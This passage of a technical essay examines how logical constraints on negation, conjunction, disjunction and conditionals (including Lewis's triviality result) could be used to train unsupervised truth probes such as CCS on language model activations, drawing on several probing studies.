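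CCS defines confidence for one statement and its negation, and this definition can be extended in several ways. Hänni and colleagues suggest requiring P(A)[1 − P(A)] = 0 for every statement. Hess and Levine suggest a penalty based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability distribution is spread. They first find the nearest coherent credences, then the most evenly spread weights that would produce them. The entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for four equal weights, 1.22 for the weights in the Lima example, 0.69 for the coin's two equal weights, and zero for a single truth assignment.

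All these terms penalise a 50 percent credence that the coin lands heads, although Hess and Levine point out that this credence is coherent. In the first three losses, the penalty on uncertainty is a separate term, so a researcher can reduce its weight or leave it out for statements that nobody could be sure about. In the product rule and semantic loss, it is part of the logical constraint itself.

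Hess and Levine also argue that a loss based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence might not need a confidence term. They suppose that the reading behind each output, before the sigmoid, contains random noise with variance S². For a statement in which the probe's intended credence is p, and its negation, the expected incoherence is then about

½ S² p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, because the sigmoid is flat at its ends and noise hardly changes the output there. Training would then favour confident probes even if the loss does not explicitly reward confidence. The argument assumes that the noise is independent for the two sentences and equally large at every level of confidence. When a model misunderstands a topic, its errors on a statement and its negation may well be related, which could reduce or remove the advantage of confident answers.

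## How can "if" statements and conditional probabilities be used?

The probabilities of A and B don't determine the probability of "A and B" because they don't show how the two statements are related. Sentences of the form "If A, then B" seem to supply that information, so a researcher might add them to a probe's training data. But "if" can express several relations, and each follows a different law.

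### Entailment, the material conditional and conditional probability

Let A be "It will rain in Lima tomorrow" and B be "Streets in Lima will flood tomorrow". Rain is rare in Lima, and a burst pipe can flood a street in dry weather, so someone might give the four cases these weights:

| Case | Weight |
|---|---|
| Rain and flooding | 0.02 |
| Rain without flooding | 0.08 |
| Flooding without rain | 0.03 |
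| Neither | 0.87 |

The probability of rain is then 0.10 and the probability of flooding is 0.05.

A entails B if B is true in every possible case in which A is true. If A entails B, P(A) cannot exceed P(B). Rain does not entail flooding, so this rule does not constrain their probabilities.

The material conditional is the statement "not A, or B". It is false only when A is true and B is false, so its probability is

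1 − P(A and not B) = 1 − 0.08 = 0.92

The conditional probability of B given A is the share of A's probability that falls on cases where B is also true:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2

The material conditional is never less probable than P(B given A). The difference is P(not A) × P(not B given A), which is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in the example. The two are equal only when A is certain or when B is certain given A.

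With these credences, most people would reject "If it rains in Lima tomorrow, streets will flood", which suggests that they judge it by the 0.2 and not the 0.92. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives arguments for and against the material conditional. The argument for it is that if all we know about two balls is that at least one is red, we can infer that if the first is not red, the second is. The argument against it is that someone can sensibly expect the Republicans to lose an election and also deny that they would double income tax if they won. On the material reading these opinions clash, because the probable defeat already makes the conditional probable.

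A probe can easily handle the material conditional when the sentence spells it out, as in "Either it will not rain, or streets will flood". If A is "it will rain" and B is "streets will flood", additivity gives this sentence a probability of 1 − P(A) + P(A and B). The same equation can penalize a probe that correctly recovers the model's credence in "If it rains, streets will flood", because most speakers treat the probability of that sentence as the probability of B given A. If the model does too, with P(A) = 0.1 and P(A and B) = 0.02, its credence is 0.2, while the equation requires 0.92. The loss is then (0.2 − 0.92)² ≈ 0.52.

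Hänni and colleagues worried that "given A, B", "A and B" and "A implies B" are hard to distinguish in natural language. One of their examples begins "Suppose that the present King of France is bald" and concludes that he has no hair. They wrote that, in the best case, a model would have a separate feature for each reading.

### Lewis's triviality result

If "if" sentences go by conditional probability, a loss could simply require

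P(if A, then B) = P(B given A)

Philosophers call this equation Adams's thesis, after Ernest Adams. David Lewis showed in *Probabilities of conditionals and conditional probabilities* (1976) that no ordinary statement can satisfy it in general.

The example shows part of the problem. Its four cases form sixteen sets, so we can build sixteen different statements from A and B using "not", "and" and "or". Their probabilities are 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.13, 0.87, 0.89, 0.90, 0.92, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 1. None of them is 0.2, so "if A, then B" cannot be any of these statements.

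It might still be a new statement with its own truth conditions. Lewis's argument covers this possibility too, and *Extension of Boolean algebra by a Bayesian operator* (2011) gives a short version. Let C stand for "if A, then B", and assume that Adams's thesis holds for a person's credences now and would still hold after the person learned something new.

1. Suppose the person learns B. B is now certain, so it is certain given A, and by the thesis C has probability 1.
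2. Suppose instead that the person learns "not B". B now has probability 0 given A, so C has probability 0.
3. C's present probability is the average of these two values, weighted by the present probabilities of B and "not B": P(C) = 1 × P(B) + 0 × P(not B) = P(B).
4. By the thesis, P(C) is also P(B given A). So P(B given A) = P(B), which means that A and B are independent.

In the example, this would make 0.2 equal to 0.05. The proof works whenever "A and B" and "A and not B" both have nonzero probability, so the thesis would make almost every pair of statements independent, which is why philosophers call the result "triviality".

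A probe can output 0.2 for "If it rains in Lima tomorrow, streets will flood", but problems arise if the loss also treats that sentence like any other. Suppose the loss requires 0.2 when the sentence stands alone, 1 after the context "Streets will flood", 0 after "Streets will not flood", and an overall probability equal to the average of the last two, weighted by the probability of each context. If the probability of flooding is 0.05, that average is also 0.05, and a probe that met the other three requirements would have a squared error of (0.2 − 0.05)² = 0.0225. Training cannot remove this conflict, because no credences satisfy all four requirements. A researcher using Adams's thesis should therefore apply it only to conditionals that stand alone, and leave out compounds such as "Streets will flood, and if it rains they will flood".

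Alan Hájek, who adds a further proof of this kind in *Triviality Pursuit*, notes that the thesis has survived many apparent refutations. One way to save it is to deny that conditionals are ordinary statements. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2022), in *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals*, add a third truth value, "neither true nor false". "If it rains, streets will flood" is then like a bet that is called off if it stays dry. It is true in 0.02 of cases, false in 0.08 and neither in 0.90. Its probability is the share of cases where it is true among those where it is either true or false, which is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2, as the thesis requires.

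Sanfilippo, Gilio and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals*, also give up the assumption that a conditional is simply true or false. Their theory avoids triviality by rejecting the import-export principle, which equates "if A, then if B, then C" with "if A and B, then C". Without that principle, learning B need not make "if A, then B" certain. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, objects to a different part of Lewis's argument, which he thinks sets an implausibly high standard for what counts as a requirement of rationality. All these replies imply that two-valued logic is the wrong source of a probe's constraints on "if" sentences whose probabilities are conditional probabilities.

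### Putting the condition in the context

A researcher can avoid the meaning of "if" by never probing an "if" sentence. The model reads "Suppose it rains in Lima tomorrow. Streets in Lima will flood tomorrow", and the probe scores only the last sentence. The output stands for P(B given A), and the definition of conditional probability supplies the constraint, which we can call the ratio rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

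The loss is the squared difference between the two sides. Bayes' rule, which Hänni and colleagues suggested adding for "conditional environments" of this kind, follows from applying the ratio rule in both orders:

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

In the example, 0.10 × 0.2 and 0.05 × 0.4 both equal 0.02. This version needs no sentence with "and" in it.

The ratio rule resembles the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A)P(B), but it holds exactly for all coherent credences. For "heads and tails" on one toss of a fair coin, it gives 0.5 × 0 = 0, because tails is impossible given heads. The rule also penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, since 0.5 differs from 0.5 × 0.5.

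The constraint P(A and B) = P(A) P(B given A) penalizes errors in P(B given A) only weakly when A is improbable. Suppose the probe correctly outputs 0.1 for rain and 0.02 for rain and flooding, but outputs 0.9 instead of 0.2 for flooding given rain. The right-hand side rises from 0.02 to 0.09, so the squared error is only 0.0049, although the conditional probability is off by 0.7. Dividing both sides by P(A) would restore the penalty but also magnify any error in P(A and B).

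A more serious danger is that the probe ignores the context. P(B given A) then equals P(B), the ratio rule becomes the product rule, and the loss again rewards the probe for treating related statements as independent. So the method works only if putting A before B changes the probe's output for B in the way that conditioning on A should.

### Do truth probes treat a premise as a condition?

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and OLMo-7B, with and without training to follow instructions. They probed a statement, the hypothesis, on its own and after one or more premises.

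Some of the texts came from EntailmentBank, a collection of school science questions with supporting facts. One question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight, with December and June as the options. The premises state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, and the hypothesis concerns one of the two answers. The remaining texts came from SNLI, which pairs descriptions of photographs. The models were not given the photographs, so they had to rely on the premise and any clues in the wording of the hypothesis.

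Each premise appeared in an affirmed version, which called it "correct", and a negated version, which called it "incorrect". The researchers also scrambled premises into random letters and swapped in unrelated ones. They distinguished three ways a probe might respond:

- A prior belief ignores the premise.
- A conditional belief takes the premise as the text presents it, so affirming and negating it should push the hypothesis in opposite directions.
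- A marginal belief relies on the model's own view of the premise, so it makes no difference whether the text calls the premise correct or incorrect.

The ratio rule needs conditional beliefs.

The next table gives results for the smaller Llama model on EntailmentBank, at the layer where each probe was most accurate. The middle columns show the average probability of hypotheses that the premises entail. The last two, which would ideally be zero, show how much an irrelevant premise changed the probability, divided by the change the real premise caused.

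| Probe | Trained with premises? | No premise | Affirmed | Negated | Scrambled, relative shift | Unrelated, relative shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (supervised) | No | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression (supervised) | Yes | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| CCS | No | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| CCS | Yes | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

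The probes respond to premises in the right direction. Their outputs for hypotheses that the premises contradict fell below 0.5 in all four rows. Even probes trained without premises responded, and the researchers found no layer where a probe was accurate but unaffected by context. But for these probes, a string of random letters moved the output about as far as the real premise did. Training with premises roughly halved the effect of the random letters. The larger Llama model was not consistently better.

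On SNLI, logistic regression trained with premises also mishandled negated premises. It gave entailed hypotheses an average probability of 0.51 alone, 0.93 after an affirmed premise and 0.77 after a negated one. These averages cannot come from coherent conditional beliefs. By the laws of probability, P(hypothesis) is a weighted average of its probability given the premise and its probability given the premise's negation, so it must lie between them. An entailing premise should raise the probability of each hypothesis and its negation should lower it, so the average after a negated premise should be below 0.51.

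The model may be mixing conditional with marginal belief, or the text may convey more than the bare negation. For example, if someone says that it is incorrect to describe a picture as "Four children are playing in some water", we may still suspect that the picture has children in it. The wording of a supposition in the context can change the model's expectations in ways unrelated to the supposition's truth.

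Instruction tuning made OLMo's later layers more sensitive to whether the text affirmed or negated the premise, which brings them closer to conditional belief. Schouten and colleagues also showed that the probe directions affect the model's inferences. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, they shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" along the probe's direction. This lowered the probability of entailed hypotheses by at most about ten percentage points and raised the probability of contradicted ones. They still concluded that the models showed only limited coherence, and that attributing beliefs to them based on current truth probes would be misleading.

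The ratio rule also has a measurement problem, because the probe measures P(A) without context and P(B given A) with context. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), the vector separating true from false statements in a LLaMA model grew by 27 to 89 percent when only the true or only the false statements had context. Some of that growth may come simply from the extra text. A probe could therefore become more confident about B after any premise, and the loss would treat this as a change in credence. Adding irrelevant premises to the training data, and penalising any change they cause in the probe's output, would counter this. That penalty alone would favour a probe that ignores context, so the data would also need pairs in which A clearly affects the probability of B.

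### Probing "Given A, B" as a whole

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) probed the conditional as a single sentence. They used three truth values, so that the model could believe a statement, reject it or suspend judgement on it. They wanted to know how stable a model's beliefs are, meaning how many of the other statements the model does not reject would leave a belief unchanged if they were assumed to be true.

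They studied 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. The statements were about locations of cities, uses of medicines and definitions of words. Some were true, some were false, and some, labeled "neither", were about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

For each model and subject, a supervised probe assigned every statement three probabilities, for "true", "false" and "neither". The researchers trained another probe on 6,750 sentences of the form "Given A, B". Its labels came from a truth table due to Cooper and Cantwell:

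| | B true | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true | true | neither | false |
| A neither | true | neither | false |
| A false | neither | neither | neither |

They then applied both probes to nearly 30 million pairs of new statements. In every pair, the probe for single statements had classified B as true and A as either true or neither.

Dies and colleagues estimated P(B given A) by the probability of "true" for the whole sentence. In the table for rain and flooding in Lima, "given rain, flooding" is true with probability 0.02, false with probability 0.08 and neither with probability 0.90. Their estimate would therefore be 0.02, whereas the usual conditional probability is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2. They chose the unscaled number so that a shift from "true" to "neither" would count as a loss of support for B. The difference matters less in their data than in the Lima example,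 because they left out every A that the probe classified as false.

The three sets of probabilities, for A, for B and for "Given A, B", are coherent if some weighting of the nine combinations in the table reproduces them all. Dies and colleagues proved that such a weighting exists exactly when four inequalities hold. Below, T, F and N stand for the probabilities of "true", "false" and "neither", and the last column gives the range of failure rates for each inequality across the 36 combinations of model and subject, from best to worst.

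| Inequality | Reason | Pairs that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| T(given A, B) ≤ T(B) | The conditional is true only when B is | 2–13% |
| F(given A, B) ≤ F(B) | The conditional is false only when B is | 45–94% |
| F(A) ≤ N(given A, B) | A false condition always makes the conditional neither | 3–32% |
| N(given A, B) ≤ N(B) + F(A) | Otherwise it is neither only when B is | 68–97% |

The reasons in the table show that coherent probabilities must satisfy the inequalities. The proof of the converse constructs the nine weights. It assigns the part of B's probabilities that the conditional does not account for to the cases where A is false, and divides the rest between "A true" and "A neither" in proportion to A's probabilities. The inequalities guarantee that none of these weights is negative.

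Even in the best combination of model and subject, only 0.21 percent of pairs satisfied all four inequalities. Most failures were small, because the limits were tight. The probe gives B a high probability of being true, so F(B) and N(B) are close to zero, and even slight doubt about the conditional can exceed them. Suppose A and B both have probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 for "true", "false" and "neither", and the conditional has 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10. The limit on "false" is 0.02 and the limit on "neither" is 0.03, so the conditional exceeds both.

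Dies and colleagues therefore also measured how far the nine numbers were from the nearest coherent probabilities, using the root-mean-square change. This distance is about 0.024 in the invented example. The median across models was 0.015 for city locations, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word definitions. By comparison, the incoherent outputs for the statements about Lima and Bogotá each had to move by 0.05. Versions of the models without instruction tuning gave similar results. The test covers one pair at a time, so even if a model passed it for every pair, a single set of weights might not fit all of the model's beliefs.

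The researchers also tried a method closer to the ratio rule. They trained a probe to assign "A and B" to one of nine classes, one for each combination of labels, and calculated the conditional probability from the result. These estimates were also close to coherent, but they changed when "A and B" became "B and A".

### How much of the coherence comes from the labels?

The truth table may explain much of this near-coherence. Each label for "Given A, B" follows from the labels for A and B, so the labels are coherent by construction. A probe that reproduced them with complete confidence would satisfy all four inequalities, whatever the model believed. The distance from coherence then largely measures how well the probes learned their labels. This distance is smallest for city locations, which Dies and colleagues describe as comparatively clear-cut.

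The same would hold for labels unrelated to truth. A researcher could sort the statements into three groups by the first letter of the name they mention, call the groups "true", "false" and "neither", and use the table to label the conditionals. If the activations encoded first letters well enough for the probes to learn these labels, the outputs would be just as coherent.

The choice of pairs makes the test even easier. When B is true and A is either true or neither, the table always labels the conditional "true". A probe that ignored A and gave the conditional the same three probabilities as B would therefore do very well. In the invented example, it would violate only the inequality F(A) ≤ N(given A, B), by 0.01. Its distance from coherence would be about 0.003, well below the medians the researchers measured. Ignoring A would also often be correct, because the location of one city usually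 has no bearing on that of another.

The actual probes did respond to A. In the median model, a belief about a city stayed above the threshold for 88 percent of the conditions on average, compared with 71 percent for medicines and 74 percent for words. This stability is somewhat related to behaviour. Dies and colleagues matched beliefs that had similar probabilities on their own, then challenged the model with prompts such as "Are you sure about that?" The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations, although the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference lay entirely above zero in only 11. The response to A therefore carries some information about the model, but it may not be a response to A as a condition, because irrelevant premises strongly moved the probes that Schouten and colleagues tested.

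A more demanding test would use pairs in which A changes the probability of B by a known amount, such as "The city is in Peru" given "The city is in South America". It would train the probe only on single statements, without labels for conditionals, so that the training could not supply the relation between the two. The ratio rule would then be a real prediction about the model. The four inequalities would be a poor substitute for the ratio rule as a training signal, because a probe that answered "neither" to everything with complete confidence would satisfy them all.

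## How far do the extra constraints narrow the set of features?

The laws for "not", "and" and "or" avoid the ambiguities of "if". A confident labelling gives every sentence a probability of 0 or 1. The fewer confident labellings a set of laws allows, the more it narrows the search, so we can measure the laws' effect by counting the labellings they allow.

### Counting the labellings

Suppose a dataset contains A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", each in a contrast pair with its own negation. The law of negation links each sentence to its negation but not to the other three, so it allows all 2⁴ = 16 confident labellings. Under the full laws, the labels of A and B determine the other two, which leaves 4 labellings, one for each truth assignment to A and B.

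| Laws applied | Confident labellings allowed |
|---|---|
| Negation | 16 |
| Negation and the bounds on "and" | 8 |
| Negation and the sum rule | 6 |
| Negation, the bounds on "and" and the sum rule | 4 |

The sum rule, P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), allows two logically impossible labellings. In both, A and B have different labels, "A and B" is true and "A or B" is false. The rule allows them because it treats the two connectives alike: exchanging "and" with "or" only reorders the right-hand side. The bounds exclude both labellings by requiring a conjunction to be no more probable than either of its parts.

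The gap grows quickly with the size of the dataset. Ten independent atomic statements have 45 pairwise conjunctions, which makes 55 sentences in total. Negation alone allows 2⁵⁵ confident labellings, about 36 quadrillion. The full laws allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these, or about one in every 35 trillion.

### Every labelling of the atomic statements survives

This reduction comes entirely from the conjunctions. Negation alone allows 1,024 labellings of the ten atomic statements, and the full laws allow all of them too, because truth tables extend any labelling of the atomic statements to all their compounds. The first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues therefore still holds for atomic questions. Whatever answers we choose, some function of the sentences gives those answers and satisfies every law.

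For example, the rule that counts letters labels "Cats are mammals" true because it has 14 letters, and "Birds can fly" false because it has 11. The truth tables then make "Cats are mammals and birds can fly" false and "Cats are mammals or birds can fly" true. These four labels are coherent, even though the rule mislabels "Birds can fly".

Their second theorem, which flips individual answers when the probe's outputs lie between 0 and 1, extends similarly. Take the coherent credences from the Lima example: 0.65 for A, 0.55 for B, 0.25 for "A and B" and 0.95 for "A or B". To flip A alone, we swap the weights within each pair of truth assignments that differ only in A. The credences become 0.35, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.60, which are also coherent. The four weights are the same numbers in a different order, so a confidence term based on their entropy is also unchanged.

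### Related statements narrow the answers further

Logical constraints rule out labellings of atomic statements only when the researcher knows a logical relation between the statements. Hänni and colleagues suggested using sentences about the heights of famous buildings, which have many such relations. For example, the statements that the Eiffel Tower is taller than 100, 200, 300 and 400 metres each entail the ones with lower thresholds, so only 5 of the 16 labellings are coherent, one for each range in which the height could fall. With four such statements about each of 30 buildings, the laws allow 5³⁰ labellings instead of 16³⁰. A feature that satisfies them must behave like a list of heights, but any list is allowed, because the height of one building doesn't logically constrain the height of another.

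Rival answers to the same question give a stronger relation. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, had a model write several solutions to each problem, then trained a probe without labels to judge them. One of their constraints says that exactly one of the different final answers is correct:

P(answer 1) + P(answer 2) + … + P(answer M) = 1

With five answers, negation alone allows 32 confident labellings, while the law that exactly one answer is right allows 5. This law assumes that the model produced the right answer. When Wang and colleagues drew ten solutions per problem from Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ten included a right answer for 91.43 percent of problems. On the rest, the law pushes the probe to accept a wrong answer.

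The same law distinguishes truth from falsehood when there are more than two answers. Reversing every label makes M − 1 of the M answers true instead of one, so the sum exceeds one by M − 2. When M = 2, the law is the law of negation and this error is zero, so the sign ambiguity remains.

### One probe for every kind of sentence

For unrelated atomic statements, the extra laws help only because a probe is much less flexible than an arbitrary function. The probe applies the same weights to every activation, whether the sentence is atomic or compound. A rival feature must therefore be readable along the same direction in both kinds of sentence, and its value for a compound must depend on its values for the parts the way truth does.

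A feature that detected an even number of letters in the whole text would fail this test. "Cats are mammals and birds can fly" has 14 + 3 + 11 = 28 letters, so the feature would label the conjunction true even though it labels "birds can fly" false.

The combination of random word and answer word that CCS wrongly picked out in the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment would fail too. Suppose the researcher draws a new random word for each of A, B and "A and B". The probe's three answers are then random and independent, and four of the eight equally likely outcomes break the truth table for "and". For ten atomic statements and their 45 conjunctions, the chance that the random words satisfy every law is 1 in 2⁴⁵, or about one in 35 trillion.

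This works only if the random words vary within a group of related sentences. If A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" all end in the same word, the probe labels all four true for "Shed" or all four false for "Banana", and both labelings are coherent. Adding "A and not B" with the same ending makes the "Shed" labels incoherent, because additivity then requires 1 = 1 + 1. A topic can act like a shared random word, since a conjunction often has the same topic as its parts.

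A linear probe can also pass the test by a less obvious route. Suppose the activation for a compound sentence records separately whether each part mentions an animal. Let x be 1 if the first part does and 0 otherwise, and let y be the same for the second part, with y = 0 when there is only one part. A linear probe can compute

σ(10 × (x + y − t))

where the threshold t is 1.5 for sentences with "and" and 0.5 for all others. The change of threshold needs only a direction that detects the word "and".

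| Parts that mention an animal | Single statement | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| One | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| Both | – | 0.993 | 1.000 |

These outputs follow the truth tables almost exactly, although the probe measures something unrelated to truth. To handle "A and not B" as well, the probe must reverse y whenever the second part contains "not". It therefore needs a direction for the exclusive or of "not" and "mentions an animal".

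Such directions seem to exist. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, gave LLaMA-2-13B statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. He expected to show that a linear probe could not detect whether a text contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not", a combination with no obvious use to the model. Instead, probes had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on every such combination he tried. A reader who tried to replicate this on a different model, combining the name with the sentiment of a product review, reached only 75 percent accuracy, compared with more than 90 percent for each feature alone.

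A commenter on the post expected these odd combinations to be less prominent than ordinary features, though Marks thought it was not obvious why they would be. If they are less prominent, a probe biased toward prominent directions would usually not find them. In that case, the extra laws exclude the animal detector in practice, though not in principle. These laws work best if the model represents the truth of a whole sentence along one direction but spreads irrelevant properties of the sentence's parts over several.

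Training a probe on one kind of sentence and testing it on the other can show whether one direction works for both. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes such an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, training probes on atomic statements and testing them on conjunctions and disjunctions of the same statements. To succeed, the model has to evaluate both parts and combine the results according to the connective. The experiment measures the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, which should exceed one half. This is a weaker requirement than coherence, because a probe could rank the conjunctions perfectly while giving every one of them a higher probability than its parts.

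The laws are also informative only when tested on new sentences. Marks had 1,500 statements and 1,500 negations, but the activations had 5,120 dimensions. With so many dimensions, a probe can fit almost any labelling of its training sentences, including one that extends the letter-counting rule to compounds by truth tables. Only compounds of unseen statements would show that the probe was not relying on a real feature.

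### Additivity fixes the sign and the scale

Additivity, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), excludes some features that satisfy both the law of negation and the sum rule. Let p be a coherent set of credences, and stretch or shrink every credence around one half:

q = 0.5 + s(p − 0.5)

When s = 1, nothing changes. When s = 0, every output is 0.5, and when s = −1, truth and falsehood change places. The law of negation holds for every value of s, and so does the sum rule. If we substitute q into either equation, all the terms that contain s cancel, and the constants on the two sides are equal. Additivity has one probability on the left and two on the right, so the substitution leaves an error of

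q(A) − q(A and B) − q(A and not B) = −0.5(1 − s)

The table applies this to the Lima credences.

| Version of the credences | A | "A and B" | "A and not B" | Additivity error | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (s = 1) | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrunk towards one half (s = 0.1) | 0.515 | 0.475 | 0.49 | −0.45 | 0.2025 |
| Constant (s = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| Reversed (s = −1) | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.60 | −1 | 1 |

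The reversed credences violate additivity by exactly 1, whatever the original credences were, so additivity removes the sign ambiguity without labels. Burns and colleagues proposed to settle the sign with the conjunction of two statements that have opposite labels. Additivity applies the same idea to every pair of statements and to credences of any size. The researcher's knowledge of which word means "and" breaks the symmetry. If the meanings of "and" and "or" were swapped, the reversed credences would be the coherent ones.

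The method depends on the model's ability to evaluate conjunctions, as Burns and colleagues said of their own proposal. Suppose a probe is imperfect and its outputs for atomic statements average 0.5. Let e be its additivity error on one group of sentences. Reversing the probe changes the error to −1 − e, so the original has the lower total loss exactly when e averages more than −0.5. This happens when the outputs for the conjunctions average less than 0.5. The choice of sign therefore depends on whether the probe's outputs are lower on average for conjunctions than for atomic statements. If longer sentences happened to raise the probe's output, additivity could select the falsehood feature.

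Additivity also rules out constant probes, which satisfy the bounds on "and". If a probe outputs the same number k for every sentence, its negation error is (2k − 1)² and its additivity error is k². The original confidence term of CCS, [min(p⁺, p⁻)]², is also k² for this probe, so additivity penalizes constant probes exactly as the confidence term does. Adding either term to the negation error gives a loss with a minimum of 0.20 at k = 0.4, the value of k that Farquhar and colleagues give for CCS.

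It would also penalise some probes that classify well. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) tested CCS on the model UnifiedQA with BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages. On activations from the part of the model that generates the answer, CCS was 97.8 percent accurate, although its outputs clustered around 0.5. On activations from the part that processes the question, its outputs looked much more confident, but it was only 52.3 percent accurate.

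Fry and colleagues concluded that we should not interpret the outputs of CCS as probabilities. CCS answers "Yes" whenever the first text in a pair has a higher output than the second, so the size of the difference affects whether the outputs satisfy additivity but not how accurate the answers are. Training a probe with additivity encourages more spread-out outputs, but a probe that classifies perfectly may need rescaling before its additivity loss is meaningful.

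### Coherent credences that contain no information

A probe that detects only connectives can satisfy additivity and all the other laws by outputting 0.5 for atomic statements, 0.25 for conjunctions of two and 0.75 for disjunctions of two. These credences give every truth assignment the same weight, so they are coherent for any number of independent statements. A conjunction of five, for example, would get a probability of 1/32. Adding more compounds of the same kind therefore does not rule out the probe.

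The probe can also mix these uninformative credences with informative ones. A weighted average of two coherent sets of credences is always coherent, because we can average the weights behind them. For example, mixing the Lima credences in equal parts with the output of the connective detector gives coherent credences of 0.575 for A, 0.525 for B, 0.25 for "A and B" and 0.85 for "A or B". Additivity fixes the scale only if the probe treats all types of sentence alike, because a probe that can lower its output for "and" and raise it for "or" can be uncertain to any degree and still satisfy the laws.

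A confidence term is therefore still necessary. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with their law for rival answers. When they required only that the probabilities sum to one, the probe drifted towards giving every answer the same probability. With five answers, for example, it could give each of them 0.2, which satisfies the law but doesn't indicate which answer is right. So they added a penalty on entropy, which is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 for five equal probabilities and zero when one answer has all the probability.

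The penalty should apply to the atomic statements, because the connective detector's outputs can look confident on compound ones. Its output for a conjunction of five statements is 1/32, which has a squared distance from zero of only 0.001, compared with 0.25 for its output of 0.5 on an atomic statement. If the penalty were averaged over a dataset made up mostly of long conjunctions, it would be low even though the detector doesn't separate true atomic statements from false ones.

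However, a confidence term cannot determine how confident the credences should be. It favours the original Lima credences over the diluted ones, but it favours a single truth assignment even more, and all three satisfy the laws. To recover the model's uncertainty as well as its answers, researchers need other evidence to set the weight of the confidence term.

Confidence also does not exclude every feature that depends on wording alone. A probe that treats every affirmative atomic statement as true outputs 1 for "A and B" and "A or B", 0 for "not A" and "A and not B", and 1 for "A or not B". These outputs match the truth assignment in which every atomic statement is true, so the probe is coherent and completely confident. It can compute them from the connective and the positions of "not", without any information about the subject.

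Wang and colleagues saw a version of this failure when they removed the constraint on rival answers. Each solution ended with either "This is a true answer." or "This is a false answer.", and the probe tended towards giving 1 to every text with the first ending and 0 to every text with the second. The constraint prevents this because five rival answers with a probability of 1 each would sum to five. Pairs such as "Lima is larger than Bogotá" and "Bogotá is larger than Lima" could prevent the same failure in a probe trained on compounds, since both statements are affirmative but they cannot both be true.

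### Normalising each type of sentence

To handle the words "Yes" and "No", CCS subtracts from each half of the data that half's average activation. A researcher could do the same for atomic statements, conjunctions and disjunctions, which would remove the directions that only identify the type of sentence. The connective detector's outputs of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75 correspond to values of 0, −1.10 and 1.10 before the sigmoid. After the subtraction all three values are 0, so the probe outputs 0.5 for everything and additivity penalises it.

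But how often a sentence is true also depends on its type. If half of the atomic statements are true and they are independent, a quarter of the conjunctions and three quarters of the disjunctions are true. Subtracting each type's average activation removes this difference. Suppose the activations contain a perfect truth feature, with a value of 2 for every true sentence and −2 for every false one. The probe should then output 0.88 for true sentences and 0.12 for false ones, whatever their type. Normalising each type separately changes these outputs as follows.

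| Type of sentence | Average reading | Readings after normalising (true, false) | Outputs (true, false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 0 | 2, −2 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| "A and B" | −1 | 3, −1 | 0.95, 0.27 |
| "A or B" | 1 | 1, −3 | 0.73, 0.05 |

The probe still classifies every sentence correctly, but false conjunctions and true disjunctions are now closer to the boundary, so noise would cause more errors there. The average squared additivity error of the truth feature also rises from 0.01 to 0.15, while that of its reversal falls from 0.78 to 0.39. Normalising therefore weakens the signal from the conjunctions' lower average, which resolves the sign ambiguity.

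The distortion would be smaller for a more confident probe. If its readings before normalising were 10 and −10, the readings for conjunctions would become 15 and −5, and the sigmoid would turn these into values close to 1 and 0. The distortion is worst when a model has moderate credences, which is also when the laws of probability add the most to the truth tables.

Balancing the data does not avoid the problem. For any two statements, exactly one of "A and B", "A and not B", "B and not A" and "neither A nor B" is true, so a complete set of conjunctions is always one quarter true. The connective detector outputs the share of true statements for each connective. This is the average of the correct credences over every way the facts could be, so a method that subtracts the detector's output from the activations also removes that part of the correct credences.

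Separate normalisation also fails to remove combinations of features. Marks subtracted separate averages from the negated and unnegated statements about cities. No linear probe could then detect "not", but a probe could still detect the exclusive or of "not" and "Alice". Similarly, normalising by connective would probably remove a detector for "and" but leave a feature that combines "and" with a random word. Only the logical constraints or the choice of data could then count against that feature.

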